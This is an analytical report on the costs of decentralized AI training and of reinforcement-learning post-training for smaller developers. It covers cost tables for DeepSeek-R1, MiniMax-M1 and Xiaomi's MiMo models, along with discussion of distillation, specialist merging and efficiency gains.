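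At d = 0.5, overhead cancels the saving once v reaches 1, because the scattered machines then do twice the work for the same result. Overhead can be low for rollouts, since INTELLECT-2's checks took little extra compute, but it can be much higher for weight updates. In an experiment cited by Gensyn, training a model across three continents, over links 100 times slower than those in a data centre, took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. That corresponds to a v of 0.7 to 2.5 if the machines are billed by the hour, so half-price machines would cost between 85% and 175% as much as the data centre. Gensyn presents the experiment as good news, and it is a technical success, but it is a poor argument for moving the trainer to save money.

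### A thousandfold gap

Pooling splits the cost of a run among many groups but, unlike renting cheaper machines, doesn't reduce the total. Suppose an RL run costs $100 million. A thousand groups could each contribute $100,000 and share the resulting model. If spreading the work also saved them 40%, 600 groups would be enough. But if the equivalent frontier run cost 3.5 times as much a year later, the pool would need 2,100 groups to keep up, or each of the 600 would have to pay $350,000.

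Pooled training has grown much faster than that. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the compute used in the largest decentralized projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest of these runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for the largest frontier models of the time, such as Grok 4.

If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year. A 1,000-fold gap then closes in

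ln(1,000) / ln(4) = 5.0 years

Epoch AI says five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold, so it may have used unrounded figures. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. A 600,000-fold increase takes 4.4 years at 20-fold a year. If the increase took five full years, the rate was about 14-fold a year, and the gap would take 6.6 years to close.

Another problem is that this trend is in pretraining, not RL. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model, and Nous Research's Consilience 40B, the three runs at the top of Epoch AI's list, are all pretraining runs. INTELLECT-2 is the only large decentralized RL run with published details, and one run can't establish a growth rate. Decentralized RL might grow faster than decentralized pretraining, because rollouts are easier to spread than weight updates, but this is a guess.

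### Folding@home and Bitcoin

To close the gap in five years, pooled runs would have to grow 20-fold a year, or 3.2 million-fold in total. Epoch AI looked at two large networks outside AI to judge how far such growth could go.

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins fold. During the Covid pandemic, its roughly 2 million devices reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days, that would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the network always runs at its peak, whereas Epoch AI assumes 30% of peak for a data centre. By Gensyn's figures, about 2,500 H100s have the same peak speed as Folding@home did. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

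Bitcoin is the more encouraging comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the Bitcoin network's computers and buildings are worth about $30 billion, based on the network's total speed and what one mining company says it pays for each unit of capacity. The same money would build an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Mining machines can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much strangers will invest in a shared network. OpenAI plans to spend more than that, about $50 billion, on compute in 2026 alone.

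From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs have room to grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current growth could last 3 to 6 years. The second part doesn't follow from the first. At 20-fold a year, that room lasts only 1.3 to 2.8 years. (Three to six years would be right for growth of fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap closes.)

| Comparison | Room to grow | Time until it is used up, at 20-fold a year | Remaining gap to the frontier |
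|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home | 50-fold | 1.3 years | about 160-fold |
| Bitcoin | 5,000-fold | 2.8 years | about 20-fold |

The last column assumes that the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year. On the Bitcoin comparison, pooled runs would come within a factor of about 20 of the frontier in 2028, then start falling further behind. That would be a remarkable achievement for small companies and volunteers, but they would still not be at the frontier.

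Folding@home may understate what volunteers could do today. Its devices averaged little more than 10¹² FLOP per second each, because many were ordinary home computers. If 2 million people had the gaming computer from the earlier example and left it on all year, they would supply the equivalent of about 670,000 H100s. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. The computers would draw a gigawatt, and their owners would pay about $1.5 billion a year for the electricity, or $745 each. If the computers ran for eight hours a night, the compute and the cost would fall by two-thirds.

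### The case for optimism

Supporters of decentralized training expect better incentives and better methods to take it beyond volunteer computing. Gensyn says frontier training already costs more than all but a handful of companies can afford. It worries that these companies will control the leading systems, and that outsiders will never be able to test good ideas at scale. It argues that more data centres would not solve this, because the labs' demand for compute grows with the supply.

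Gensyn's alternative is a market in which anyone with a suitable device can sell compute. It argues that this would lower prices for most training by bringing in new competitors. Cryptocurrency methods would let strangers pay one another and coordinate without a central company, and contributors could own a piece of the models they helped train. Gensyn concedes that earlier projects had to stay comparatively small because volunteers bore all the costs, but points out that networks with financial rewards have gathered far more compute.

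Pluralis reduces the memory each machine needs by giving it only some of the model's layers. The machines have to pass intermediate results to one another, which Pluralis compresses by up to 100 times. According to Epoch AI, the company has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on a volunteer network. The method should suit larger models better. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data the machines exchange but quadruples the computation they do, so slow links hold them up less.

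Nous Research works on reducing the data machines send when each trains its own copy of the model. Its DeMo method sends the largest changes first and holds the small ones until they add up. A related method, DisTrO, was supposed to reduce communication by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, though Gensyn noted that nobody had yet confirmed this. Prime Intellect has gone furthest with RL, where contributors who generate rollouts don't need to exchange gradients.

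There is decent evidence that bandwidth won't limit distributed training for some time. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and used only two basic methods to save bandwidth. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger over the same links. A model that size would usually be trained on about eight times as much data too, which would take about 64 times the compute. INTELLECT-1 also seems to have used its compute about as efficiently as a centrally trained model, since Epoch AI estimates that it performed about as well as a small Qwen model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute.

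These results make a strong technical case for much larger runs, but they don't show where the compute would come from. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly 1/300 the rate of a single frontier data centre.

### Who has the world's AI chips?

Most AI compute is outside the frontier labs, at least for now. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Its median estimates for the five best-equipped labs add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18%. The world total is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how long chips take to go into use after they are sold. If the delay is six months instead of three, the total falls to 12 million and the five labs' share rises to about half.

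That leaves between 6 and 10 million H100 equivalents, but few of them are idle or owned by small organisations. These chips run recommendation systems for social media, generate images and video, and serve models from smaller companies, among other things. Epoch AI also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A pooled project that wants data-centre chips would mostly rent them from the same companies that supply the labs.

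The labs' share of compute is also growing. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40–50% in 2027. He expected the two companies to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028 if nothing slowed them down. His reason is that they earn more from a chip than anyone else can. Anthropic's annual revenue per megawatt has reached $50 million, on compute that mostly costs $10 million to $15 million, so it can outbid other customers and still make money.

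The 30% may be too high. Patel also said that each company would grow from 2 gigawatts or less at the start of 2026 to a little over 5 by the end, while the world added about 30. Together they would account for 6 or 7 of those 30 gigawatts, or a little over a fifth.

In Epoch AI's own illustration, the two companies' share of the world's compute grows slightly more slowly. If they start with 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples, they would reach 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. At that pace they would have 47% at the end of 2028, just short of the majority that Patel predicts.

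Patel's forecast depends on several things he is unsure about. To take 70–80% of new compute in 2028, the two companies might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much. Safety rules could also stop the two companies from releasing their best models, which would reduce how much they could pay for compute. He cited OpenAI's two-week training pause as a sign of this.

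Compute outside OpenAI and Anthropic can grow quickly even as its share of the total shrinks. In Epoch AI's illustration, it grows about 18-fold in three years while its share falls from 80% to 53%. The supply of chips therefore doesn't rule out a much larger pool, but anyone who wants those chips has to compete for them.

### What would pay the contributors?

A pooled project has to pay data-centre owners at least what they could earn elsewhere. Patel argues that anyone can make money at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt by renting a rack of new Nvidia chips, downloading an open model such as China's Kimi, and selling its output. Some owners can earn more. SpaceX, for example, has rented compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so owners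 probably won't run out of customers soon.

Donations can cover part of the bill, as they did for Folding@home. They work best when each person gives little, and $745 a year for electricity is a lot to ask of 2 million people. Governments, foundations or companies could pay instead, but they would then simply be buying compute, and would save money only if the scattered machines were cheaper.

Cryptocurrency could raise much larger sums. Bitcoin miners have bought billions of dollars' worth of machines because the network pays them in coins they can sell. A training network could pay contributors in its own coins, but someone would have to buy them. If the buyers are speculators, the network can fund these payments only as long as the coin's price holds. If they are customers who need the coins to use the model, the money ultimately comes from the model's sales.

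A project that publishes its weights will find it difficult to sell its model, because any company can download it and offer it at little more than the cost of running it, without paying anything towards the training. The network could instead keep the weights secret and give contributors a share of the income. Pluralis's method of splitting a model might help keep the weights secret, since no contributor needs a complete copy. The model would still have to be good enough to compete with those that anyone can download for free, and contributors would not know whether it was until after training.

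Owners of gaming cards give up the least income by taking part, because their machines can't run the large models that customers pay most for. A project that trains a small model could therefore pay them little more than the cost of electricity.

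## What have smaller developers paid for reinforcement learning?

Developers outside the frontier labs have spent between a few hundred dollars and about half a million dollars on RL to train good reasoning models. These figures usually cover only the final, successful run and leave out the developer's spending on experiments, failed runs, data and staff. Often somebody else has paid for the base model. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $534,700 on the RL run for its M1 model, which was less than 0.4% of its research compute spending over about a year.

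### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of cheap RL, but outsiders could only estimate its cost for the first eight months after its release. Epoch AI relied on Erdil's estimate that the RL generated 2 trillion tokens, used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek published its own cost figure in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* article by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks down the cost, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

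| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was a preliminary model that DeepSeek trained with RL without first showing it any worked examples. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek then trained R1 in several stages, two of which used RL.

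The two RL rows add up to 142,000 GPU-hours, or $284,000. Pretraining used 2.664 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so RL used about 5% as many, not 20%.

Erdil's FLOP estimate was too high. An H800 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so 142,000 GPU-hours at full speed would yield 5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than he estimated. Using 8-bit numbers for generation would raise this limit, but chips don't get close to full speed in RL. At 10% of the 16-bit peak, the run would have performed about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

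The number of tokens is the most likely source of the error. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters give almost exactly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek probably generated far fewer tokens. When it applied the R1-Zero method to a smaller Qwen model, it used 512 rollouts per step. If R1-Zero had the same batch size and ran for 10,000 steps, with 10,000 tokens per rollout, it generated about 51 billion tokens, or about a fortieth of the 2 trillion.

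The cost was only 3.5 times lower than estimated, rather than 40 times lower, because a second error partly offset the first. Erdil's $1 million is about what 6 × 10²³ FLOP would have cost at the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. The rough token count above implies that R1-Zero's chips ran at only about 4% of their peak, so each FLOP cost much more.

The correction also delays You's forecast of when RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs. Starting from 5 × 10²² FLOP, RL had to grow about 2,000-fold, not 170-fold. At a tenfold increase every three to five months, that takes 10 to 17 months instead of 7 to 11.

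### MiniMax-M1 and smaller runs

MiniMax spent more than DeepSeek on a model of similar size. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the full RL run took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, at a rental cost of $534,700. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, so a developer can do RL on this scale entirely on rented machines.

Many RL projects are far smaller. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the costs of several open projects. DeepScaleR, which continued the training of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, took 3,800 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and cost about $4,500. Training a model with 4 billion parameters took roughly 1,536 H100-hours, which comes to about $3,800 at the April 2026 rental price of $2.49 an hour. Open-RS3 reported using 96 hours on the even cheaper A40.

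Where a project in that comparison had published no GPU-hours, the researchers worked them out from its training scripts. The cost they give for their own method includes a search over four settings and the selection of the final version, which the other projects' figures may leave out.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes in unusual detail a project that adapted an existing model to Indian languages. The released RL run lasted 40 steps and took 763 GPU-hours on H200s. Continued pretraining, in which the developer trains an existing model on more text, took about 35,000 GPU-hours in all, and fine-tuning took another 17,000. RL was 1.4% of the recorded total.

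Academic experiments are at the bottom of the range. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), for example, used RL to train models to bargain, and each run took at most 24 hours on 8 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours.

The table below compares these runs with the two older ones from Nvidia and Microsoft, whose RL bills many smaller companies could also have paid. An asterisk marks a conversion at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour for 2025 or $3 for 2026. The GPU-hours for Phi-4-reasoning are also based on the assumption that the chips ran at 10% of their peak.

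| Date | Model or project | GPU-hours for RL | Cost of RL | RL compared with pretraining | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 142,000 | $284,000 | 5% of the GPU-hours | Base model, earlier experiments |
| 2025 | DeepScaleR | 3,800 | $4,500 | Unknown | Base model, DeepSeek-R1's training |
| 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 | $280,000* | Under 1% of the FLOP | Base model, examples from DeepSeek-R1 |
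| 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | About 140* | About $300* | Under 0.01% of the FLOP | Base model, examples from o3-mini |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | 258,000 | $534,700 | Roughly 15% of continued pretraining alone | Base model, continued pretraining, tests of the method |
| May 2026 | Bargaining models | Up to 192 per run | Up to $600* | Unknown | Base model, about 15 times as many GPU-hours across the project |
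| October 2026 | Indian-language model | 763 | $2,300* | 2% of continued pretraining | Base model, fine-tuning, discarded runs |

The percentages don't reliably show how much RL a model received. Nvidia used almost exactly as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek, but its percentage is much lower, partly because its base model came from Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than ten times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3. The dollar column is a better guide to what a developer can afford.

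### Costs that somebody else has paid

DeepSeek's $294,000 came on top of the roughly $6 million it had spent on the base model, DeepSeek-V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Anyone can now download DeepSeek-V3 for free, so a newcomer wouldn't need to spend the $6 million again. But it would still depend on DeepSeek or another company publishing a good enough base model.

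MiniMax's figure leaves out more, including the training of its base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens before RL. Science, mathematics, code, books and reasoning-related text made up 70% of those tokens. DeepSeek-V3 took 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. If MiniMax's model needed the same GPU time per token for each active parameter, the extra training would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours and cost $3.4 million, six times as much as the RL. This estimate is rough because the two models have different designs, and it excludes the original pretraining.

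Fortune (2025) described M1 as 200 times less expensive to train than GPT-4. The comparison apparently counts only the $534,700 RL stage for M1 but all of the training for GPT-4, since 200 times $534,700 is $107 million. Including the estimated cost of M1's continued pretraining reduces the ratio to about 28.

RL can look even cheaper when a model learns from another model's reasoning. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, but that excludes the cost of developing the R1 models, whose reasoning V3 was partly trained on. The RL costs of Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning likewise exclude the cost of the models they learned from.

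### Data and staff

DeepSeek's data bill of $10,000 covers only computing. The company fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples with an average of 5,400 tokens each. It also had human annotators check reasoning that a model had rewritten in a more conversational style, and their pay isn't in the table. MiniMax prepared 41 kinds of logic task and built software environments in which M1 could practise fixing real programs. Neither company says what this work cost. (For comparison, $294,000 would buy fewer than 15 of the imitation websites that OpenAI has bought by the hundred.)

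The reported computing cost of $294,000 also excludes staff pay. Guo and colleagues number almost 200. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If only 30 people had worked on R1 for six months, at an average of $150,000 a year, their pay would have come to $2.25 million, almost eight times the computing cost. These staffing figures are hypothetical, but any realistic staff cost would be large compared with $294,000.

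Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu each spend more on compute across the whole company than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. The two comparisons are compatible because a company uses far more compute than its final training runs need. But in a tiny project, staff almost always cost more than compute. The $4,500 that DeepScaleR spent on compute would pay a junior DeepSeek researcher for one or two weeks.

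### Experiments and failed runs

A developer needs many attempts to find a recipe that works. MiniMax found that the standard GRPO method worked badly with its model's unusual architecture. It traced the problem to a rule that left out rare but important words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change in the model's reasoning. The company then devised CISPO and compared it with two other methods on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also had to fix a numerical mismatch between training and generation that had stopped rewards from rising. The $534,700 covers only the full run that followed this preparation.

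DeepSeek similarly tested its approach on a model with 30 billion parameters before scaling up. The cost table excludes those tests, which ran on older A100 chips.

These extras can add a lot to a small project. The bargaining study used about 3,000 GPU-hours for RL. It trained buyers, sellers and both together, with two RL methods. If that means six production runs of at most 192 GPU-hours each, then at least 1,850 GPU-hours, more than 60% of the total, went to comparison tests and discarded debugging runs. The project also spent about $2,000 on commercial models, mainly to test them as bargainers and to use GPT-5.2 as the judge. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed attempts took 31% of all GPU-hours used in the main RL stage.

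The best evidence for larger companies comes from MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which had to disclose their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models. They converted each model's training FLOP into dollars, using a range of chip efficiencies and rental prices, and matched each period of spending to models released about a quarter later.

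| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Zhipu, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. "Everything else" includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, but this is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could remove only the final video runs, not the experiments behind them. Zhipu's real total may be higher, since the disclosed figure covers compute from outside suppliers but not hardware the company owns.

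At both companies, then, the final runs account for less than a quarter of the spending. If the same ratio held for M1's RL, developing it would have cost between $2.4 million and $4.3 million in total. But the ratio covers all kinds of training, and nobody has shown that it holds for RL alone. RL was fairly new to these companies in 2025, so they may have needed more experiments than usual.

A company that follows others should in theory need fewer experiments, because it can read published recipes, hire people who already know what works, and avoid approaches that have failed elsewhere. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their study of RL, worth about $1.2 million at $3 each, and anyone can use the recipe they found for free. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research compute on final runs than OpenAI did, which fits this theory, but Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's.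 Estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, are too few to show how much a follower saves, but they do show that MiniMax and Zhipu still spent several times more on other research compute than on final runs.

### Is post-training becoming inaccessible?

In his November 2026 talk at Cornell, Lambert argued that "frontier, complete post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible" because it needs so many resources. He compared this to pretraining in early 2023. Lambert is executive director of Trillium Labs and has worked on open post-training for years, so he knows the costs well. He also has an interest in persuading people to fund such work, and he said the problem is solvable with enough money and commitment.

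The table doesn't show that RL in general is becoming unaffordable. The cheapest runs from 2026 cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, which a university group can easily afford. Even a modest start-up could afford what DeepSeek paid, if it already had a base model and a working recipe.

Lambert's claim is about complete post-training at the frontier, which now involves much more than one RL run. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training a model to predict human preferences, and RL. The 2026 recipe uses several specialist models, and each needs its own fine-tuning and RL before the developer can train the final model.

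If a developer trained five specialists and each cost as much as M1's RL run, the five runs would cost $2.7 million. If experiments and other research added as much as they did for MiniMax and Zhipu, the total would be between $12 million and $22 million, not counting the final stage, staff or environments. This illustrative total is probably low, because many tasks now take much longer than the mathematics and programming problems of 2025.

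Microsoft AI's largest RL job gives a better idea of the current scale. At the earlier assumption of $4 per chip-hour, its 4,864 chips cost about $19,500 an hour, or $14 million a month. M1's entire RL budget would cover a little over a day of this. Lambert doesn't count Microsoft AI among the frontier labs, so those labs may well be running larger jobs.

The richest labs are also moving further ahead. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 28 times what the two Chinese companies spent on research compute in the periods their disclosures cover.

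So Lambert is right that a university group or a small start-up can't pay for complete frontier post-training. The evidence that costs have grown "rapidly" is weaker. The largest runs in the table are from 2025, and Microsoft AI's job comes from a much richer company, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast costs have grown for smaller developers.

His comparison with pretraining is also less gloomy than it sounds. Universities could not afford frontier pretraining in 2023 either, but less than two years later DeepSeek pretrained V3, a strong base model, in a final run that cost about $5.3 million. Anthropic spent a total of $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, not far above the $357 million that MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed. Companies the size of MiniMax and Zhipu can still afford a full post-training programme, though a much smaller one than a frontier lab's.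 The realistic choice for a group with $100,000 is to improve a published model at one kind of task.

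## Can a smaller developer keep up without matching the budget?

A smaller developer doesn't have to repeat all the work a frontier lab has paid for. It can train on stronger models' answers, copy published methods, and wait for better techniques to make last year's results cheaper. Partly by doing this, companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have stayed roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models with perhaps a tenth of the compute. But these companies are far richer than a university group or a network of volunteers.

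### What $2.6 million bought Xiaomi

The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi provides the best recent evidence that a modest RL budget can be enough. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with about a trillion parameters, and $0.9 million for a smaller version. The table gives Xiaomi's own measurements of the finished larger model and two American models.

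| Test | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| AutomationBench (office work across several programs) | 53.1 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Terminal Bench 4.0 (complex command-line tasks) | 34.9 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

Xiaomi's model is close to the other two on DeepSWE and ahead on AutomationBench, but far behind on ExploitBench. If a few million dollars of RL can produce these results, a frontier lab's much larger RL budget seems to be a smaller advantage than its size would imply.

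However, about three-quarters of the model's improvement on DeepSWE over its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, came before the $2.6 million RL run. The predecessor scored 19.0. The new model scored 58.4 after new pretraining, further training on records of agents at work, and a short round of fine-tuning. RL then raised its score to 72.6.

Those earlier stages cost more than the RL. Xiaomi pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens. If pretraining took the same GPU time per token and active parameter as DeepSeek-V3's, it cost about $12 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If final runs also made up the same share of research compute as at MiniMax and Zhipu, the whole effort cost roughly $65 million to $120 million. Xiaomi, a large electronics company, can afford that, but most developers can't.

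Running the rollouts on cheaper machines would have made little difference. Rollouts made up 44% of the RL bill, so halving their cost would have saved about $570,000.

### Learning from a stronger model

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer gives tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers. The developer throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict the rest token by token. The student doesn't have to discover the solutions by trial and error, and it learns from every token instead of from one score per rollout.

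DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, using about 4 billion tokens of examples. One pass over those tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 30% of an H800's peak speed, that is about 700 GPU-hours, or $1,400, compared with 142,000 GPU-hours for R1's own RL. Epoch AI compares the results by model size, and they were very good for the price.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA (science) |
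|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, but less than half of R1's scores on the harder AIME and on GPQA. Distillation therefore seems to save much more compute when judged by MATH alone. Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models matched models trained with several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, and with hundreds of times as much or more on MATH.

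The savings from distillation are smaller when the student model has to be good at many things. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as an upper limit for that case. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

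Based on this patchy evidence, Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the gap by a factor of four, for example, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, but a hundredfold gap would still be 25-fold. Distillation therefore helps most when the student model's developer already has a fairly large compute budget.

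Collecting the data for distillation is not a serious obstacle. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could come to 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

### Why agents need their own practice

Distillation from finished transcripts works less well for agents, because the student only sees situations the teacher got into. If the student makes a mistake the teacher never made, it may have no example of how to recover. If it had a 1% chance of such a mistake on each turn, it would get through a 249-turn software task without one only about 8% of the time. *MiMo-V2.6* mentions the same weakness in training on demonstrations of long tasks.

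In RL, the model practises in situations created by its own choices. Epoch AI cites Lambert's view that reasoning well across many environments typically requires large-scale RL, and expects that companies with little compute will still have to build environments and do RL themselves. Distillation can let them skip the early stage, when a weak model fails at almost every task and learns nothing, but they still have to pay for the long rollouts that follow.

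### Merging specialists

On-policy distillation combines the two approaches. The student attempts the task itself, and the teacher then reads the attempt and gives its own probability for each token that the student wrote. Each token receives the advantage

Aₜ = ln(teacher's probability of token t / student's probability of token t)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the advantage is −2.3 and the trainer makes that token less likely. If the probabilities were 60% and 90%, the advantage is +0.4 and the trainer makes it more likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every step of its own attempt, including its mistakes.

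Xiaomi used this method to combine several specialist models, as the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains. The company first fine-tuned one general model, then used RL to train separate teachers for search, programming, mathematics, safety and other areas. Finally, the general model attempted tasks from all these areas, with the relevant teacher guiding it on each. The teacher could also be a fine-tuned model or an earlier version of the general model.

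| Test | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing programs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The merged model did as well as its teacher in mathematics and almost as well in programming. But it gained only a third of the web-research teacher's lead and became worse at creative writing. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* therefore overstates the result when it claims that merging keeps the best teacher's performance in every area.

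DeepSeek merged its own specialist models in a similar way, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the number of teachers at more than ten. DeepSeek compared student and teacher on every possible next token, not just the one the student wrote. This gives a more accurate signal but needs more data from the teacher.

It is unclear whether merging lowers the total compute. A teacher the same size as the student adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 8, but the student should need far fewer tokens. Unlike in GRPO, the student can learn something even from a group of rollouts that all fail.

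The merging stage is probably cheap for this reason, but the developer first has to pay for every specialist's RL. Training specialists separately may still save money if one general run would have kept damaging old skills while improving new ones, or if the developer can retrain a single weak specialist without repeating the rest. Nobody seems to have published a full cost comparison.

Xiaomi has since moved towards a single large run, training MiMo-V2.6 on programming, office tools, design and security tasks together. It used merging afterwards, partly to add skills that are hard to score automatically, such as developing long games. It also found that it could shorten the merging stage by having the student model continue a stored transcript for one turn instead of redoing the whole task.

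A smaller developer can avoid the cost of training specialist models by using a published model as the teacher. It usually can't do this with the best closed models, because the companies that sell access to them generally don't provide probabilities for text that another model wrote.

### Cheaper methods every year

Better methods also reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed capability level. Some researchers estimate that this compute falls about 3-fold a year, and others about 6-fold. Estimates of catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reach a level somebody has already reached, run from 16-fold to 60-fold. Catch-up can be faster because it includes gains from copying, such as training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Adding the gains from distillation to a catch-up estimate would therefore count them twice.

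Suppose that a certain level costs $100 million today and that a developer has $1 million. If the cost falls g-fold a year, the developer can afford that level after

ln(100) / ln(g)

years. The last column of the table shows what a frontier run would cost by then if it also costs $100 million today and its cost grows 3.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the old level costs $1 million | Cost of a frontier run by then |
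|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | $19 billion |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | $2.5 billion |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | $800 million |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | $410 million |

On any of these estimates, a small developer can match today's frontier results within a few years, though the frontier labs will have advanced by then. The example leaves out falling chip prices, which would shorten the wait somewhat.

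None of these estimates measures RL specifically. RL could be improving faster because it is newer. Progress could also look slower because the tasks keep getting longer.

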